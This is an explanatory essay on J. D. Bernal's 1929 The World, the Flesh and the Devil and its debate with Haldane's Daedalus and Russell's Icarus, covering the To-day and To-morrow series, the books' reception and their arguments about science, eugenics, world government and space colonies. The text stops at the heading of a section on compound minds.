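# J. D. Bernal's The World, the Flesh and the Devil (1929) and its debate with Haldane's Daedalus and Russell's Icarus

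## The book series and how the three essays came to be published

*The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929) is a short book in which the Irish physicist J. D. Bernal predicted that people would leave the Earth, exchange their bodies for machines and join their minds together. It belonged to To-day and To-morrow, a series of 110 small books about the future that the London firm Kegan Paul published between 1923 and 1931. The biochemist J. B. S. Haldane opened the series with *Daedalus, or Science and the Future* (1923), a mostly hopeful survey of what science might do next. The philosopher Bertrand Russell answered him with *Icarus, or The Future of Science* (1924), a much gloomier book. All three men were asking whether science would make human life better.

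Haldane (1892–1964) taught biochemistry at Cambridge and became a pioneer of mathematical genetics. He had fought in the First World War, and *Daedalus* opens with what he saw there. Russell (1872–1970) was already famous, both as co-author with Alfred North Whitehead of *Principia Mathematica* and as an opponent of the war. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Russell, Bertrand*, he lost his Cambridge fellowship because of his pacifism and was imprisoned for it in 1918. Bernal (1901–1971) used X-rays to work out the structure of crystals, from 1923 at the Royal Institution in London and from 1927, according to Physics World's *J D Bernal genius yes sage no*, as Cambridge's first lecturer in structural crystallography. His politics at the time are less clear. Ego Media's *The To-Day and To-Morrow Book Series, 1923–1931* calls him a committed Marxist, while Verso's *Red Scientist* dates the essay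 to the time "before and while he was becoming a Marxist".

### How a talk became a series

C. K. Ogden, who edited the series, is now best known for Basic English, a version of the language reduced to 850 words for international use. In Cambridge before the war he ran the Heretics, a discussion society, and the *Cambridge Magazine*. Florence, in *Cambridge 1909-1919 and its Aftermath*, remembers him as a tireless collector of well-known names. After G. K. Chesterton addressed the Heretics in 1911, Ogden sent him a picture of himself making notes in a cab, then printed the reply, in which Chesterton asked why the members were so weak-minded as to admit to being heretics. Russell was among the magazine's pre-war contributors. Its stated policy was to welcome every point of view and promise each a fair hearing, and Ogden seems to have followed much the same policy in his later book series.

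Max Saunders, a literary scholar and the main historian of the series, writes in *Post-War Imagination and the Narrative of (Future) History* (2018) that it "came about by accident". By his account, Ogden invited Haldane to read a paper to the Heretics, which he did on 4 February 1923. The paper was so good that Ogden, who advised Kegan Paul on what to publish, arranged for the firm to bring it out as a book that November. Haldane expanded parts of it first, and warned in a short preface that critics would object to its "undue and unpleasant emphasis on certain topics". Most of the fuss was about ectogenesis, his word for growing a human embryo to birth outside a mother's body.

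Nobody had yet mentioned a series. *Daedalus* did well, Ogden began asking his friends for companion volumes, and Russell wrote *Icarus*, which came out in February 1924. Ogden must have turned to Russell on the strength of the first few weeks, since *Daedalus* did not reach its second impression until March. Kegan Paul's dust jacket presented *Icarus* as "a companion volume" to Haldane's book. SF Encyclopedia's *To-day and To-morrow* calls it a riposte, which is more accurate, because Russell names Haldane in his first sentence and begins disagreeing with him in the second.

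From then on the publishers advertised the books as a set. Most contributors followed the series title by describing the present state of a subject (the "to-day") and then projecting it forward (the "to-morrow"), usually by fifty to a hundred years. Most also took a title from Greek or Latin and added a subtitle such as "the future of" something. *Morpheus*, for example, dealt with sleep and *Bacchus* with wine. Oxford University Press' *To-Day and To-Morrow* (2019) suggests that the classical names were "a bit of camouflage", or at least a provocation, on books whose authors mostly wanted to be rid of old institutions. The subjects ranged from physics, war and marriage to clothes, swearing and the future of nonsense. SF Encyclopedia counts only eighty-six volumes, but Saunders, who has listed them all, counts 110.

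Kegan Paul used the disagreements between its books to sell the series. The catalogue at the back of later copies of *Daedalus* promised readers "one book frequently opposing the argument of another". For example, Dora Russell, then married to Bertrand, wrote *Hypatia* as an answer to Anthony Ludovici's anti-feminist *Lysistrata*. One author predicted that the United States would absorb Canada, and another wrote a volume to deny it. Haldane and Russell had set a pattern, and W. R. Inge, the Dean of St Paul's, was already reading the books that way when he wrote in the *Morning Post* that *Daedalus*, *Icarus* and F. C. S. Schiller's *Tantalus* "supplement or correct one another".

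Projecting the present forward tends to miss whatever has no present form. According to Ego Media, the whole series misses the computer. H. Stafford Hatfield came closest to anticipating it in *Automaton* (1928), where he observed that engineers had built machines to outdo human limbs and instruments to outdo human senses, but still lacked a "mechanical brain" to connect the two. He did not see how anyone would make one. A year later, Bernal imagined keeping the living brain and attaching machinery to it.

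### Sales of the first two books

Each volume cost two shillings and sixpence. Ego Media describes several as best-sellers, including Haldane's and Russell's. The printing history in *Daedalus* shows that Kegan Paul printed it eight times between November 1923 and March 1928, including four times in the first nine months. The catalogue in the eighth printing lists *Icarus* as being in its fourth London impression.

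The books sold faster in the United States. E. P. Dutton of New York issued both in April 1924, and an early American list of the series has only four titles. By June 1925 Dutton had gone through nine printings of Haldane's book and seven of Russell's. Five reprintings fall in the same months for both books, two of them in December 1924, which suggests that Dutton was treating them as a pair. Printings vary in size, so these counts don't give the number of copies, but they do show steady demand for both books on both sides of the Atlantic, and rather more for Haldane's in London.

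The books also interested other writers. According to Oxford University Press, Winston Churchill read *Daedalus* and at once wrote an essay called "Shall We All Commit Suicide?". James Joyce read twelve volumes of the series, T. S. Eliot reviewed some, and Evelyn Waugh offered one on the future of intoxication, which the publishers turned down. Reviewers disagreed about how bleak *Icarus* was. The *Observer* found "utter pessimism" in it, while the *Daily Herald* thought it was stimulating and left one "not at all discouraged".

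### Bernal's "Possibilities"

Ogden commissioned both famous and young writers, and for many of them the volume was a first book. Bernal was one of the young writers. He was in his late twenties, had recently returned to Cambridge, and was known, if at all, to crystallographers. Forty years later he called the essay "the first I ever wrote" and said he was still very attached to it.

Kegan Paul first advertised Bernal's book as *Possibilities*. The catalogue in the eighth printing of *Daedalus* lists it under that title as "nearly ready" and promises that it will be "as startling as Daedalus itself", which was by then about five years old. Ego Media suggests that the working title may owe something to A. M. Low's *Wireless Possibilities* (1924), an early volume in the series that forecast pocket radios for talking to friends in the street. Bernal probably changed the title late, because the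 same catalogue lists S. Radhakrishnan's *Kalki*, published in 1929, as already in print. The last chapter of the finished essay is still headed "Possibility".

The new title came from Christian teaching, in which the world, the flesh and the devil are the three enemies of the soul. Other contributors had already chosen titles from outside the classics, such as *Cain*, on crime. Bernal's choice was partly mischievous, but it was also practical, because a mythical figure can stand for one subject and he had three. At the end of his first chapter he writes that humanity has always been engaged in three struggles: with the "massive, unintelligent forces of nature", with living things and its own body, and with its own "desires and fears". He used the three enemies as headings for these struggles and added the word "rational" before "soul" in the subtitle. Haldane had covered much the same sequence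 in a sentence near the end of *Daedalus*, moving from space and matter through the body to the "dark and evil elements" in the soul.

### The press in 1929

The popular papers had fun with Bernal's book. In *Worldly Devils*, McCray quotes the *Daily Herald*'s headlines from February 1929: "NO MORE SEX!", "MEN WITH EARS UNDER LUNGS" and "WHAT HUMANS MAY BE LIKE ANOTHER DAY". Of Bernal's three enemies, a sub-editor evidently thought the flesh would sell newspapers, and chose it over space travel.

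A much better notice appeared ten months later, on 21 December 1929, when the *Taranaki Daily News* in New Zealand published an unsigned article, *The Man of the Future*, about a "briskly dogmatic and provocative essay" by a young Cambridge scientist. The reviewer, who had plainly read the book, follows Bernal from rockets to travelling asteroids, then to the brain kept alive in a network of machinery and the merging of one brain with another. The reviewer compares the result with the long-lived Ancients of Bernard Shaw's *Back to Methuselah* and thinks Bernal has outdone them.

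The reviewer, writing in a provincial daily within a year of the book's publication, then raises two objections. The first is that Bernal has not distinguished the brain from the personality. He seems at times to notice this, the reviewer writes, but has to pass over it because observational science gives him no way to deal with it. The second is whether the scientist, as a man, desires any of this. Bernal admits that his picture is repulsive, and on the reviewer's reading he escapes the objection only by supposing that future people will have learned to like it. The article concludes that "The end is negation", since God, the Earth, the body and finally the individual mind have all gone by the book's last page. The reviewer also puts a serious question to Bernal. If people do not want such a future more than "the old heaven and the old earth", in what sense has science made them masters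 of their fate?

### Science fiction and the reissues

Bernal's book was less successful than *Daedalus* and *Icarus*. In *Galactic gadgetry*, a 1995 review in Times Higher Education, the novelist Arthur C. Clarke calls it the most remarkable and far-seeing volume of the series, but says the other two had the greatest impact at the time. The copyright page of the 1970 London edition lists no other printings between 1929 and 1970, whereas *Daedalus* had gone through eight impressions in under five years.

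Many science fiction writers read Bernal's book. Clarke credited it with inspiring "legions" of them, and elsewhere called it "the most brilliant attempt at scientific prediction ever made". The critic Robert Scholes thought it "probably the single most influential source of science fiction ideas". Such praise is hard to check, and novelists' accounts of their own work are more useful evidence. SF Encyclopedia's *Bernal, J D* notes that Olaf Stapledon acknowledged Bernal's influence in the preface to *Star Maker* (1937). In a 1993 *New Scientist* article that Shalizi reports in *In the Future*, John Brunner said that the essays by Haldane, Russell and Bernal had together inspired two generations of writers, and that his own *Stand on Zanzibar* was one of the results. Resemblance alone is weaker evidence, because SF Encyclopedia acknowledges that some authors used Bernal's ideas without having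 heard of him, and some of those ideas were already in circulation. Clarke believed that Bernal was probably the first to imagine what is now called a cyborg, but Ego Media points to a 1927 pulp story, Francis Flagg's "The Machine Man of Ardathia", in which people live for 1,500 years in transparent cases with mechanical devices built into their bodies. The story also has "ectogenic incubators", so Flagg seems to have known at least about Haldane.

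Indiana University Press issued a second edition of Bernal's book in 1969 and Jonathan Cape a London one in 1970, with a new foreword that Bernal had signed in November 1968. In 1995 Krishna Dronamraju, a former colleague of Haldane's, reprinted *Daedalus* with commentaries by eight scientists. Routledge reissued nearly the whole series in 2008, but hardly anyone noticed. Interest picked up after Saunders published *Imagined Futures* (2019), which The Spectator's *Back to the future* (2020) called the first serious study of the series as a whole. Tribune's *When Science Met Socialism* (December 2020) mentions a recent edition of Bernal's book from the left-wing publisher Verso. University of Birmingham's *Behind the FUTURES series* describes a set of new essays modelled on Ogden's series, which another publisher launched in November 2020. Saunders's *The To-day and To-morrow Reader* (2025)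 reprints eleven of the original volumes complete, with *Daedalus*, *Icarus* and *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* in its opening part on science and technology.

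## Haldane's hope and Russell's fear, 1923–1924

### The case against science

Haldane begins *Daedalus* by arguing for the other side, using two scenes he remembers from the war. In the first, a battle in 1915, great masses of black and yellow smoke tear up the ground, and the few men among them look so unimportant that one might take them for the smoke's servants. Three years later, he adds, the men would have been running from "gigantic steel slugs", which Saunders identifies as tanks. In the second, three guests at a dance in India, where Haldane was recovering from a shrapnel wound, go out to look at a new star. The popular theory was that two stars had collided. Haldane suggests that it may have been the last judgment of a world, or "a too successful experiment in induced radio-activity" by its inhabitants, and that the two could be the same event.

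Haldane also considers a possibility "even more horrible" than science destroying humanity outright, which he takes from the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler. In *The Book of the Machines*, a mock treatise on the evolution of machines in *Erewhon* (1872), Butler asks whether man might become "a sort of parasite upon the machines", an "affectionate machine-tickling aphid". In Haldane's harsher version, the engines take over human activities one after another, keep man for a time to help them reproduce, and finally drive him from the mastery of the planet. Haldane asks whether humanity is heading towards the condition of the factory hand who minds a machine all day, but he never really answers Butler. He comes closest when he later remarks that he does not regret losing the farm labourer to the factory, since the factory worker seems to him "a higher type of person from most points of view".

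Haldane grants that a universal protest could still stop scientific research, but he doesn't expect one. Capitalists will protect the scientist as "one of the geese which produce golden eggs", and rival nations will not give up the advantages of research. The Labour Party, the likeliest alternative government, was the only British party with research in its programme. Even a worldwide collapse of civilisation would probably only postpone the problem for a few thousand years. Haldane also doesn't expect scientists to run out of questions soon. G. K. Chesterton's novel *The Napoleon of Notting Hill* imagined that invention would cease and hansom cabs would still be running a century later, and Haldane notes with some pleasure that a museum had acquired one within six years. The political scientist Charles Rubin, in *Daedalus and Icarus Revisited* (2005), points out that Chesterton was making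 fun of people who, like Haldane, predict the future.

### Perversion, ritual and ectogenesis

Haldane deals fairly quickly with physics and chemistry. In four hundred years, he thinks, rows of metal windmills will cover England, and on windy days their surplus power will split water into hydrogen and oxygen, to be burned when the wind drops. He expects that within about 120 years chemists will make a complete diet from materials such as coal and atmospheric nitrogen, and farming will become a luxury. But he thinks the centre of science has moved to biology, and he considers H. G. Wells a generation out of date because Wells formed his ideas when physics and chemistry were at the centre.

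Haldane defines a biological invention as a new relationship between people and other living things, or between one person and another, that belongs mainly to biology rather than to physics, psychology or ethics. He counts six. The four prehistoric ones are the domestication of animals, of plants and of the fungi that make alcohol, and an unnamed invention that turned men's attention to women's faces and breasts. The two modern ones are killing bacteria and contraception. People regard a new machine or chemical as a blasphemy, he writes, but "every biological invention is a perversion". Such inventions tend to "begin as a perversion and end as a ritual". His example is milk, which ought to be an almost sacramental bond between mother and child. People extract it from a cow, then drink it, cook it or let it rot into cheese. Nobody minds, though the thought of drinking any of the cow's other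 secretions is revolting. The customs around milk and beer are now so settled that Haldane finds something slightly disgusting in milking a cow by electricity or drinking beer out of a teacup.

Haldane's title comes from Greek myth, in which Daedalus made possible the mating that produced the Minotaur. Haldane is impressed that no god ever punished Daedalus for it.

The claim is shaky as history. Rubin objects that Haldane offers no evidence that anyone was ever revolted by milk, alcohol or women's faces. Sanitation and birth control are better examples, but Rubin adds that even in these cases, growing acceptance doesn't settle whether the original objections were sound.

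Haldane invents a "rather stupid" Cambridge undergraduate, reading an essay to his supervisor 150 years in the future, to show a perversion after it has become routine. Saunders observes that writing about the future as if it were history makes radical inventions seem familiar, and the undergraduate's dullness adds to this effect. The undergraduate reports, without much interest, that an artificial alga made to fertilise the soil once escaped into the sea, set the surface of the tropical Atlantic to jelly for two months and turned the oceans purple. It also made food so cheap that it ruined the farming countries and helped bring on "the disastrous events of 1943 and 1944".

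He then comes to ectogenesis. Two scientists, Dupont and Schwarz, produce the first ectogenetic child in 1951, using an ovary taken from the victim of an aeroplane accident and kept alive in fluid. They fertilise the eggs fairly easily but take until the fourth year to work out how to nourish the embryo. Their successors can keep an ovary alive for as long as twenty years, collect an egg from it every month, fertilise 90 per cent of the eggs and grow the embryos for nine months. The news causes a sensation, because deaths already outnumber births in most civilised countries. The Pope and the Caliph condemn the practice in 1960. France, the first country to adopt it officially, is producing 60,000 children a year by 1968, and by the student's own time women bear fewer than 30 per cent of British children. Haldane drew partly on real research, and the student mentions that Heape had moved rabbit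 embryos from one female to another by 1901 and that Brachet had kept some alive in serum for several days in 1913.

Once reproduction no longer depends on sexual love, somebody can choose the parents. In the student's world only a small proportion of men and women become ancestors of the next generation, and he credits this selection with startling improvements, from more first-class music to fewer convictions for theft. He thinks civilisation would have collapsed without ectogenesis, because the "less desirable members of the population" were having more children than everyone else. This was a standard fear in eugenics, the programme of changing a population's inherited traits by controlling who has children. Haldane had little respect for the eugenists of his day. He describes their ideal official as a compound of "the policeman, the priest and the procurer", and according to Popular Science's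 *How predicting the future shifted from fiction to fact* he vocally opposed forced sterilisation. But he also writes, in his own voice, that the eugenists will probably see their ends "attained in a very different manner", so in 1923 he objected more to their methods than to their aim.

The student never says who does the selecting. Haldane himself imagines that voters might, and pictures election placards three hundred years in the future with the slogan "Vote for O'Leary and more girls" or the promise of a prehensile tail for voters' great-grandchildren.

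### The baby with the matches

Haldane himself raises the objection that perhaps only a being who has learned self-control should have such powers. On this view, people who possess science are like "a baby with a box of matches". He replies that the answer "may, I think, be found in the daily papers".

There he had found the League of Nations, then three years old. Idealists had been telling people for centuries to give up war and unite under one government, but people had ignored them as long as they had any alternative. Haldane credited the League to men like the chemists Black and Kekulé and the flight pioneer Langley. By increasing human power over nature, such men had made war so destructive that governments had to set up the beginnings of an international authority.

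Haldane generalises from this that applied science tends to make injustices worse until they are "too intolerable to be borne". Ordinary people, who had ignored the prophets and poets, then put a stop to them. He cites Marx's theory of industry as one example, though he thinks Marx's remedy somewhat artificial. Ectogenesis would be another, because it would be intolerable in a society with the present relations between classes and between the sexes, and people would have to change those relations. Moral progress is so difficult, he argues, that one should welcome anything that makes it "the naked alternative to destruction", however horrible the stimulus.

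Haldane's hope is grim. He expects that it "may take another world-war or two" to convert the majority to world government, and takes some satisfaction in the thought that rabid nationalists will not be able to stay behind the front line next time, because the fighting will reach everywhere. If the war wrecks the chance of world organisation, he thinks mankind will have to wait a couple of thousand years for another, which is nothing to a geologist. He refuses to say whether humanity will survive. The prospect is "only hopeful if mankind can adjust its morality to its powers", and the adjustment will be painful, since greater power can turn a virtue into a vice. Resignation during an epidemic was once pious, but he thinks it deserves punishment now that people understand hygiene, and that modern weapons have made patriotism "a world-devouring conflagration".

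Haldane's evidence for this is thin. He relies mostly on the League, and he admits that people had already begun to react against the mood that produced it. The argument also fits badly with his earlier point about milk. If people get used to each new invention until it seems natural, they may also get used to the injustices that come with it and never find them intolerable.

### Russell's reply

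Russell was concerned about who would use science. According to Rubin, *Icarus* began as a contribution to a Fabian Society series of talks called "Is Civilization Decaying?". Russell writes that he would like to agree with Haldane, but that "a long experience of statesmen and governments" has made him sceptical. He fears that science will be used to promote "the power of dominant groups" instead of making people happy.

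Russell starts with the wolf, which has trouble finding food and needs a fierce appetite. Its descendant the dog has the same appetite but an easier life, and overeats whenever its owner lets it. Russell argues that science has changed human circumstances just as suddenly, while the instincts for power and rivalry are as strong as ever. "Over-eating is not a serious danger," he writes, "but over-fighting is." In his account, people first used the extra productivity from science to have more children, then to live more comfortably, and now increasingly to prepare for war.

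Science has also made society far more organised, and Russell proposes a way to measure this. He defines the intensity of organisation for one person as the proportion of that person's acts that some group determines by orders or advice, and for a community as the average over its members. A miner follows his employers' orders at work and his union's decisions in a strike. He votes for one of two or three candidates the parties have picked, and the state decides how his children will be taught. An illiterate peasant escapes nearly all such control. Railways, telegraphs and cheap newspapers have raised the intensity by letting a few people at the centre send orders, move troops and supply opinions.

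Russell, in spite of "a temperamental leaning to anarchism", thinks that an industrial world needs more organisation than it has, and he objects that almost all existing organisation stops at the national frontier. He argues that the men who run big business are too rich to care much about money and enjoy winning instead. He compares this to football, where two teams could score many more goals if they combined and kicked the ball through each goal in turn, but nobody suggests it. Ordinary citizens, he says, cheer for their own side without knowing what they are supporting, and much of the labour that machines save goes into armaments and propaganda.

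Russell promises at the start of *Icarus* to leave the future of biology to Haldane, but he discusses eugenics because he counts human physiology among the "anthropological" sciences. He supposes that governments will acquire the right to sterilise people and will use it first to reduce "imbecility", which he considers "a most desirable object". In time, he thinks, officials will treat opposition to the government as proof of imbecility, and they may eventually count everyone who fails the usual school examinations as an imbecile too. He doubts that they would have approved of Dickens's father, the model for Mr Micawber, and does not claim to know how many imbeciles ought to outweigh one Dickens.

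Russell argues that scientists miss this danger because they imagine that people like themselves will administer their reforms. Campaigners for women's votes had made the same mistake about the future woman voter, and socialists were making it about the socialist state. But "a reform, once achieved, is handed over to the average citizen". Average officials would therefore control breeding, and they might well choose prime ministers and bishops to father half the next generation, whereas Haldane's student had expected selective breeding to produce better music.

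The two men also disagree about drugs and glands. Haldane looks forward to controlling the passions by "some more direct method than fasting and flagellation", and to treating perverted instincts "by physiology rather than prison". Russell imagines the same technique in the hands of an oligarchy. If temperament depends on the glands, the state could inject the children of the powerful with a disposition to command and the children of workers with a disposition to obey, and "the most eloquent Socialist oratory would be powerless" against it. The only difficulty would be to keep the obedient workers ferocious towards foreign enemies, and Russell is confident that official science would solve it. He adds that the theory about glands need not be right, so long as physiologists find some way to control emotion.

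This considerably weakens Haldane's central argument, though Russell doesn't spell out how. Haldane was relying on injustice to become intolerable, and a government that could make people obedient by injection could always prevent that.

In principle the same injections could make rulers kind. Russell imagines a secret society of physiologists kidnapping all the rulers of the world on the same day and filling them with benevolence, so that Lord Curzon would suddenly wish the Indian nationalists well. But the physiologists would have to take the drug themselves first. Otherwise they would prefer to earn titles and fortunes by injecting ferocity into army recruits. Russell concludes that only kindliness can save the world, and that people who knew how to produce it would not do so unless they were already kind.

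This is a good joke, but it proves less than Russell wants. The plot needs only a few kind physiologists, and Russell has just described a small group who behaved better than their neighbours. Some early Quaker shopkeepers thought it a lie to ask for more than they would accept, so they refused to haggle, and they grew rich because customers found fixed prices convenient. Rubin brings up the same shopkeepers and asks why kindly impulses, if they can be so useful, couldn't replace rivalry.

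Russell's remaining hope is that conquest will produce a world government. He expects that it will soon be technically possible to run the whole world as one economic unit, and that if two groups then fight for mastery, the winner may be able to impose such a government. It would be "cruel and despotic" at first, but after half a dozen failed revolts the losers would give up, and the rulers would feel secure and become less tyrannical. Life would become bearable and perhaps eventually more democratic than before. Part of his case is openly racial. He fears that birth control will leave the white nations badly outnumbered, and he expects a world government to make "subject races also less prolific". Rubin remarks that a government of this kind was unlikely to start from political equality.

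On his last page Russell suggests the United States as the conqueror and calls such domination "the only solid hope". In the final sentence he more or less withdraws that hope. He writes that the Roman Empire was sterile, and so perhaps "the collapse of our civilization would in the end be preferable to this alternative".

### Optimist and pessimist

Readers usually take Haldane for the optimist and Russell for the pessimist, but the description suits Russell better. Saunders calls *Icarus* a "pessimistic counterblast", and The Spectator contrasts Russell's "generally dystopian view" of scientific progress with Haldane's "scientific utopianism". Yet *Daedalus* expects another world war or two and closes with the scientist growing proud of his "ghastly mission". *What is the Future of Civilisation?*, a review printed in the *Socialist Standard* in May 1925, found the book "only cautiously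 optimistic", which is much more accurate. Russell's pessimism is also qualified, since he is describing what will happen "while we retain our present political and economic institutions".

Rubin argues that the usual labels hide the real disagreement, which is about moral progress. Haldane thinks morality has to change as human power grows. Russell thinks human nature will stay much as it is and has too little kindness to control the new powers. In Rubin's words, "Russell disarms virtue, Haldane relativizes it." Neither asks what a good human life would consist of, so neither can say whether science is bringing it nearer. Rubin presses this hardest against Haldane. If scientists keep changing the conditions of life and morality simply follows, whatever they are able to do will come to seem right, and moral progress means only that "might makes right".

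That is a little unfair to Haldane, who plainly thinks that war was an evil before science magnified it and that the prophets who condemned it were right. But he also tells his readers "not to take traditional morals too seriously", and he never explains which parts they should keep. Rubin is less convincing when he finds the same "anti-human conclusion" in both books, because Haldane leaves open whether humanity will survive, and Russell says only that collapse would "perhaps" be better than a worldwide empire.

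The Oxford philosopher F. C. S. Schiller thought that both men were too pessimistic. In *Tantalus, or The Future of Man*, Schiller (1924) agreed that science had armed a Stone Age savage, but proposed to improve him by gradual eugenic reform, without waiting for Haldane's ectogenesis. Russell feared that the ruling cliques would take over any such scheme, and Schiller replied that it could succeed only with the support of an educated and enthusiastic public. But Russell had already argued that the people with military and economic power control the schools and the press, so it is unclear who would educate that public.

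## Bernal's proposal: leave the Earth and replace the body

### One field at a time

Bernal opens his essay by warning that people confuse "the future of desire and the future of fate". Anyone who wants to predict scientifically, he writes, must first put aside any wish for one outcome over another. These wishes most distort forecasts of the near future, where the forecaster still cares about the people involved. Forecasts of the distant future go wrong because people mistake the accidents of their own society for permanent features of the universe. He complains that even the more enlightened prophets stop at "some static Utopia", although all the evidence points to ever faster change.

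Bernal takes his main principle from the geologist Charles Lyell, who held that the present state of things, and the forces acting in it, already contain the future. He admits that nobody can allow for a discovery that nobody has imagined, though one such discovery might "turn aside the whole course of development". He also admits that the speed of a science is unclear even when its direction is known. Because the sciences affect one another, this uncertainty grows the farther ahead one looks.

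Bernal imagines each field advancing while everything else stays as it is, much as an experimenter with too many variables changes one at a time. He then combines the results, which have to be consistent with one another. For example, chemists cannot control life before they have very advanced chemical apparatus. One advance may also make another pointless, so nobody would need a synthetic food industry, for instance, if animals could run directly on blood.

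Bernal's three fields, which gave the book its title, are the struggles with nature, the body and the mind. They parallel the list of conquests that Haldane, in *Daedalus*, expected from science. Haldane counts space and time separately from matter, while Bernal's "world" includes all three, and both men group animals and plants with the human body. Bernal had evidently read *Daedalus*, since he names Haldane twice and mentions "the dreams of Daedalus". But he credits nobody with the scheme, and the Christian formula in his title would have given him the same order anyway.

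Bernal and Haldane also mean different things by the conquest of space. Bernal wants people to leave Earth and live in space. Haldane mostly means faster transport and communication, until any two people on Earth can be "completely present to one another". His only comments on communication between planets are that people will certainly attempt it and that he has no idea whether it is possible.

### Rockets, sails and the hollow globe

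Bernal starts with materials, the subject he knew best. He writes that scientists were beginning to understand the forces that bind atoms together and would soon design substances to order instead of modifying stone, metal and wood. Goldschmidt in Oslo was already reproducing the structures of existing substances with different atoms to make harder or softer versions. Bernal expects such work to end the age of metals, with its mines and furnaces, and begin one of light, elastic fabrics. Like Haldane, he looks forward to synthetic food, and he adds that cookery will at last rank with the other arts.

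The next step is to leave the Earth. A rocket moves by throwing matter backwards, and the faster it throws the matter, the less it has to carry. Hot gas does this badly, because its molecules fly in all directions and only their average backward motion propels the rocket. Bernal thinks rockets may eventually use a beam of charged particles instead. He also suggests that Professor Japolsky's "magneto-fugal waves", a sort of magnetic smoke ring that would carry energy through space without spreading out, may already have solved the problem. His 1968 foreword lists space travel by rocket as already achieved.

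The first ships would be cramped, with crews of enthusiasts who might have to abandon ship and parachute home. Later ships might need no fuel. Sunlight pushes slightly on whatever it hits, so it could drive a ship with acres of metal sail as far as the orbit of Neptune. The ship could then tack back towards the sun to gather speed for another run.

Bernal thought the main reason to go into space was to gain more of the sun's energy, which earlier writers had missed because they were interested in visiting planets. The Earth catches only about one part in two billion of that energy, and people who could live on sunlight in open space would have far more. He expected them to build repair bases first, since a damaged ship could hardly survive a landing on Earth, and then permanent colonies for navigators, scientists and anybody dissatisfied with life on the ground.

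Bernal's colony is a hollow sphere about ten miles across. The builders fasten a small asteroid to a ship, hollow out the asteroid and use the rubble to make the first shell, which they gradually enlarge and thin. A hard transparent skin keeps in the air and lets in sunlight. Under it, a fluid like chlorophyll or some electrical device captures the energy. The next layer, perhaps a quarter of a mile thick, stores solid oxygen, ice and carbon. Inside that layer, machinery regulates the air and recycles all the waste. The people live in the middle. Bernal compares the globe to an enormously complicated single-celled plant and expects it to reproduce by building a new globe against its outer wall.

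The inhabitants would have no gravity. A good jump would send them spinning across to the other side, and they could wear short wings to steer. If someone put down a cup of tea, the tea would stay behind as a quivering ball.

Weightlessness would also give the globe more usable space, because people could use its whole volume instead of just a floor. Bernal says that an interior eight miles across would contain as much effective space as a countryside 150 miles square with fifty feet of air above it. The globe's volume would be about 268 cubic miles (4/3 × π × 4³). Fifty feet of air above 22,500 square miles of countryside is about 213 cubic miles, so Bernal's comparison understates the space by about a fifth. He suggests a population of twenty or thirty thousand, which would give each person the equivalent of roughly a square mile of country.

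Bernal considers the objection that life in so small a place would be extremely dull. He replies that ancient Athens was small too, that the globes would keep in touch by wireless and by ship, and that people who loved nature could still have the Earth, which would run wild once nobody needed to farm it. But he concedes that the objection is valid if people have "not in any way changed", and he asks the reader to assume some of the changes from his later chapters. His method was to hold humanity fixed while the material world advanced, but he abandons that rule before he finishes with the first field.

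By the end of the chapter, Bernal imagines that as the globes compete for sunlight, some colonists will set out for other stars on journeys of hundreds or thousands of years. Their descendants will eventually turn the stars into efficient heat engines to make the energy of the universe last longer. He thinks people themselves will have changed radically long before then.

### Surgery instead of breeding

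Bernal sees two ways to change the species. One is to alter the germ plasm, the period's term for hereditary material, and the other is to alter the living body. He calls the first "the favourite of Mr J. B. S. Haldane" and grants that it might produce as much variety as breeders have produced in dogs and goldfish, and perhaps even new species. But he expects it to be slow and "finally limited by the possibilities of flesh and blood". He also considers hereditary material so hard to reach that merely isolating it would take surgery.

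Haldane wrote in *Daedalus* that there might be "equally great possibilities" in improving the individual directly. But he thought people could still only guess at the obstacles, and he called selection the line of attack "most obvious to a Darwinian".

Later discoveries favored Haldane's choice more than Bernal had expected. Bernal's 1968 foreword calls the double helix, the structure of DNA, the greatest discovery in all modern science. The germ plasm, his "very inaccessible unit", turned out to be made of DNA, so biologists had begun to understand it within his lifetime. He does not mention how this affects his argument. His other objection still stands, because better breeding would not replace the body.

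Bernal argues that people have been adding to their bodies ever since an ape-like ancestor picked up a stone. Clothes and spectacles are more lasting additions, but nearly all additions so far have stayed outside the body. He thinks the decisive step will be to put a foreign object into living tissue. He also calls evolutionary changes "perversions", such as when part of a fish's gut became a swimming bladder and the bladder became a lung. Haldane had used the same word for human inventions that seem indecent at first. If nature works this way too, calling surgery unnatural is hardly an objection to it.

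### The life of a mechanised man

Bernal asks the reader to imagine, as a fable, an eminent physiologist who breaks his neck "in a super-civilized accident", or wears out, and has to choose between giving up his body and giving up his life. A brain with a supply of fresh blood can still think. Experimenters had already achieved this with a dog, which Bernal counts as three-quarters of the way to doing it with a person. A brain cut off from the world would be as good as dead, so surgeons would have to connect its nerves to machinery. He thinks they could, because nerve impulses are electrical.

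Mechanised life, at first a rescue, might then become the normal second half of a person's life. Bernal's mechanised man starts in one of Haldane's ectogenetic factories. Bernal thus keeps Haldane's most notorious invention but drops the selective breeding that went with it. The man then spends between sixty and 120 years in an ordinary body. Bernal calls this the larval stage, and fills it with dancing, poetry and love-making. Surgeons then rebuild the man during a "rather unpleasant" chrysalis stage, after which he learns to use his new senses and limbs.

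Bernal's transformed man is something like a short cylinder. The case is made of a rigid fibrous material and holds the brain in a bath of fluid, while an artificial heart, lungs and digestive system outside the case supply it with blood. The eyes look into an optical box, which he can switch between periscopes, telescopes, microscopes and television. Smell and taste become methods of chemical analysis. The limbs are arranged like a crustacean's and range from tiny manipulators to powerful levers, and there are special organs for repairing the other organs. He can add senses for radio waves, X-rays and ultra-violet light, and may use his old pain nerves to detect mechanical faults. He can expect to live three hundred years, or perhaps a thousand.

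He can also walk, travel fast or fly to some extent, but rarely chooses to. Most of his sense organs are separate, distant machines that he controls temporarily and that other people can operate equally well.

This weakens Bernal's reply to an obvious objection, that very responsive machines outside an unaltered body would do just as well. He answers that an early mechanised man might be less capable than a healthy one but "would still be better off than a dead man", which justifies the operation only for the dying. He adds that the natural human make-up must sooner or later become "the limiting factor", and that the mechanised man will then pull ahead. This may be true, but Bernal admits that people might have far to go before they reach the limit, and he does not show that surgery is the only way past it. If anyone can operate the distant machines, somebody with ordinary hands and good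 controls could presumably operate many of them too. Direct nerve connections would let one person run more machines at once than two hands and two feet allow, but that advantage is not an obvious reason to give up a body.

### Compound minds

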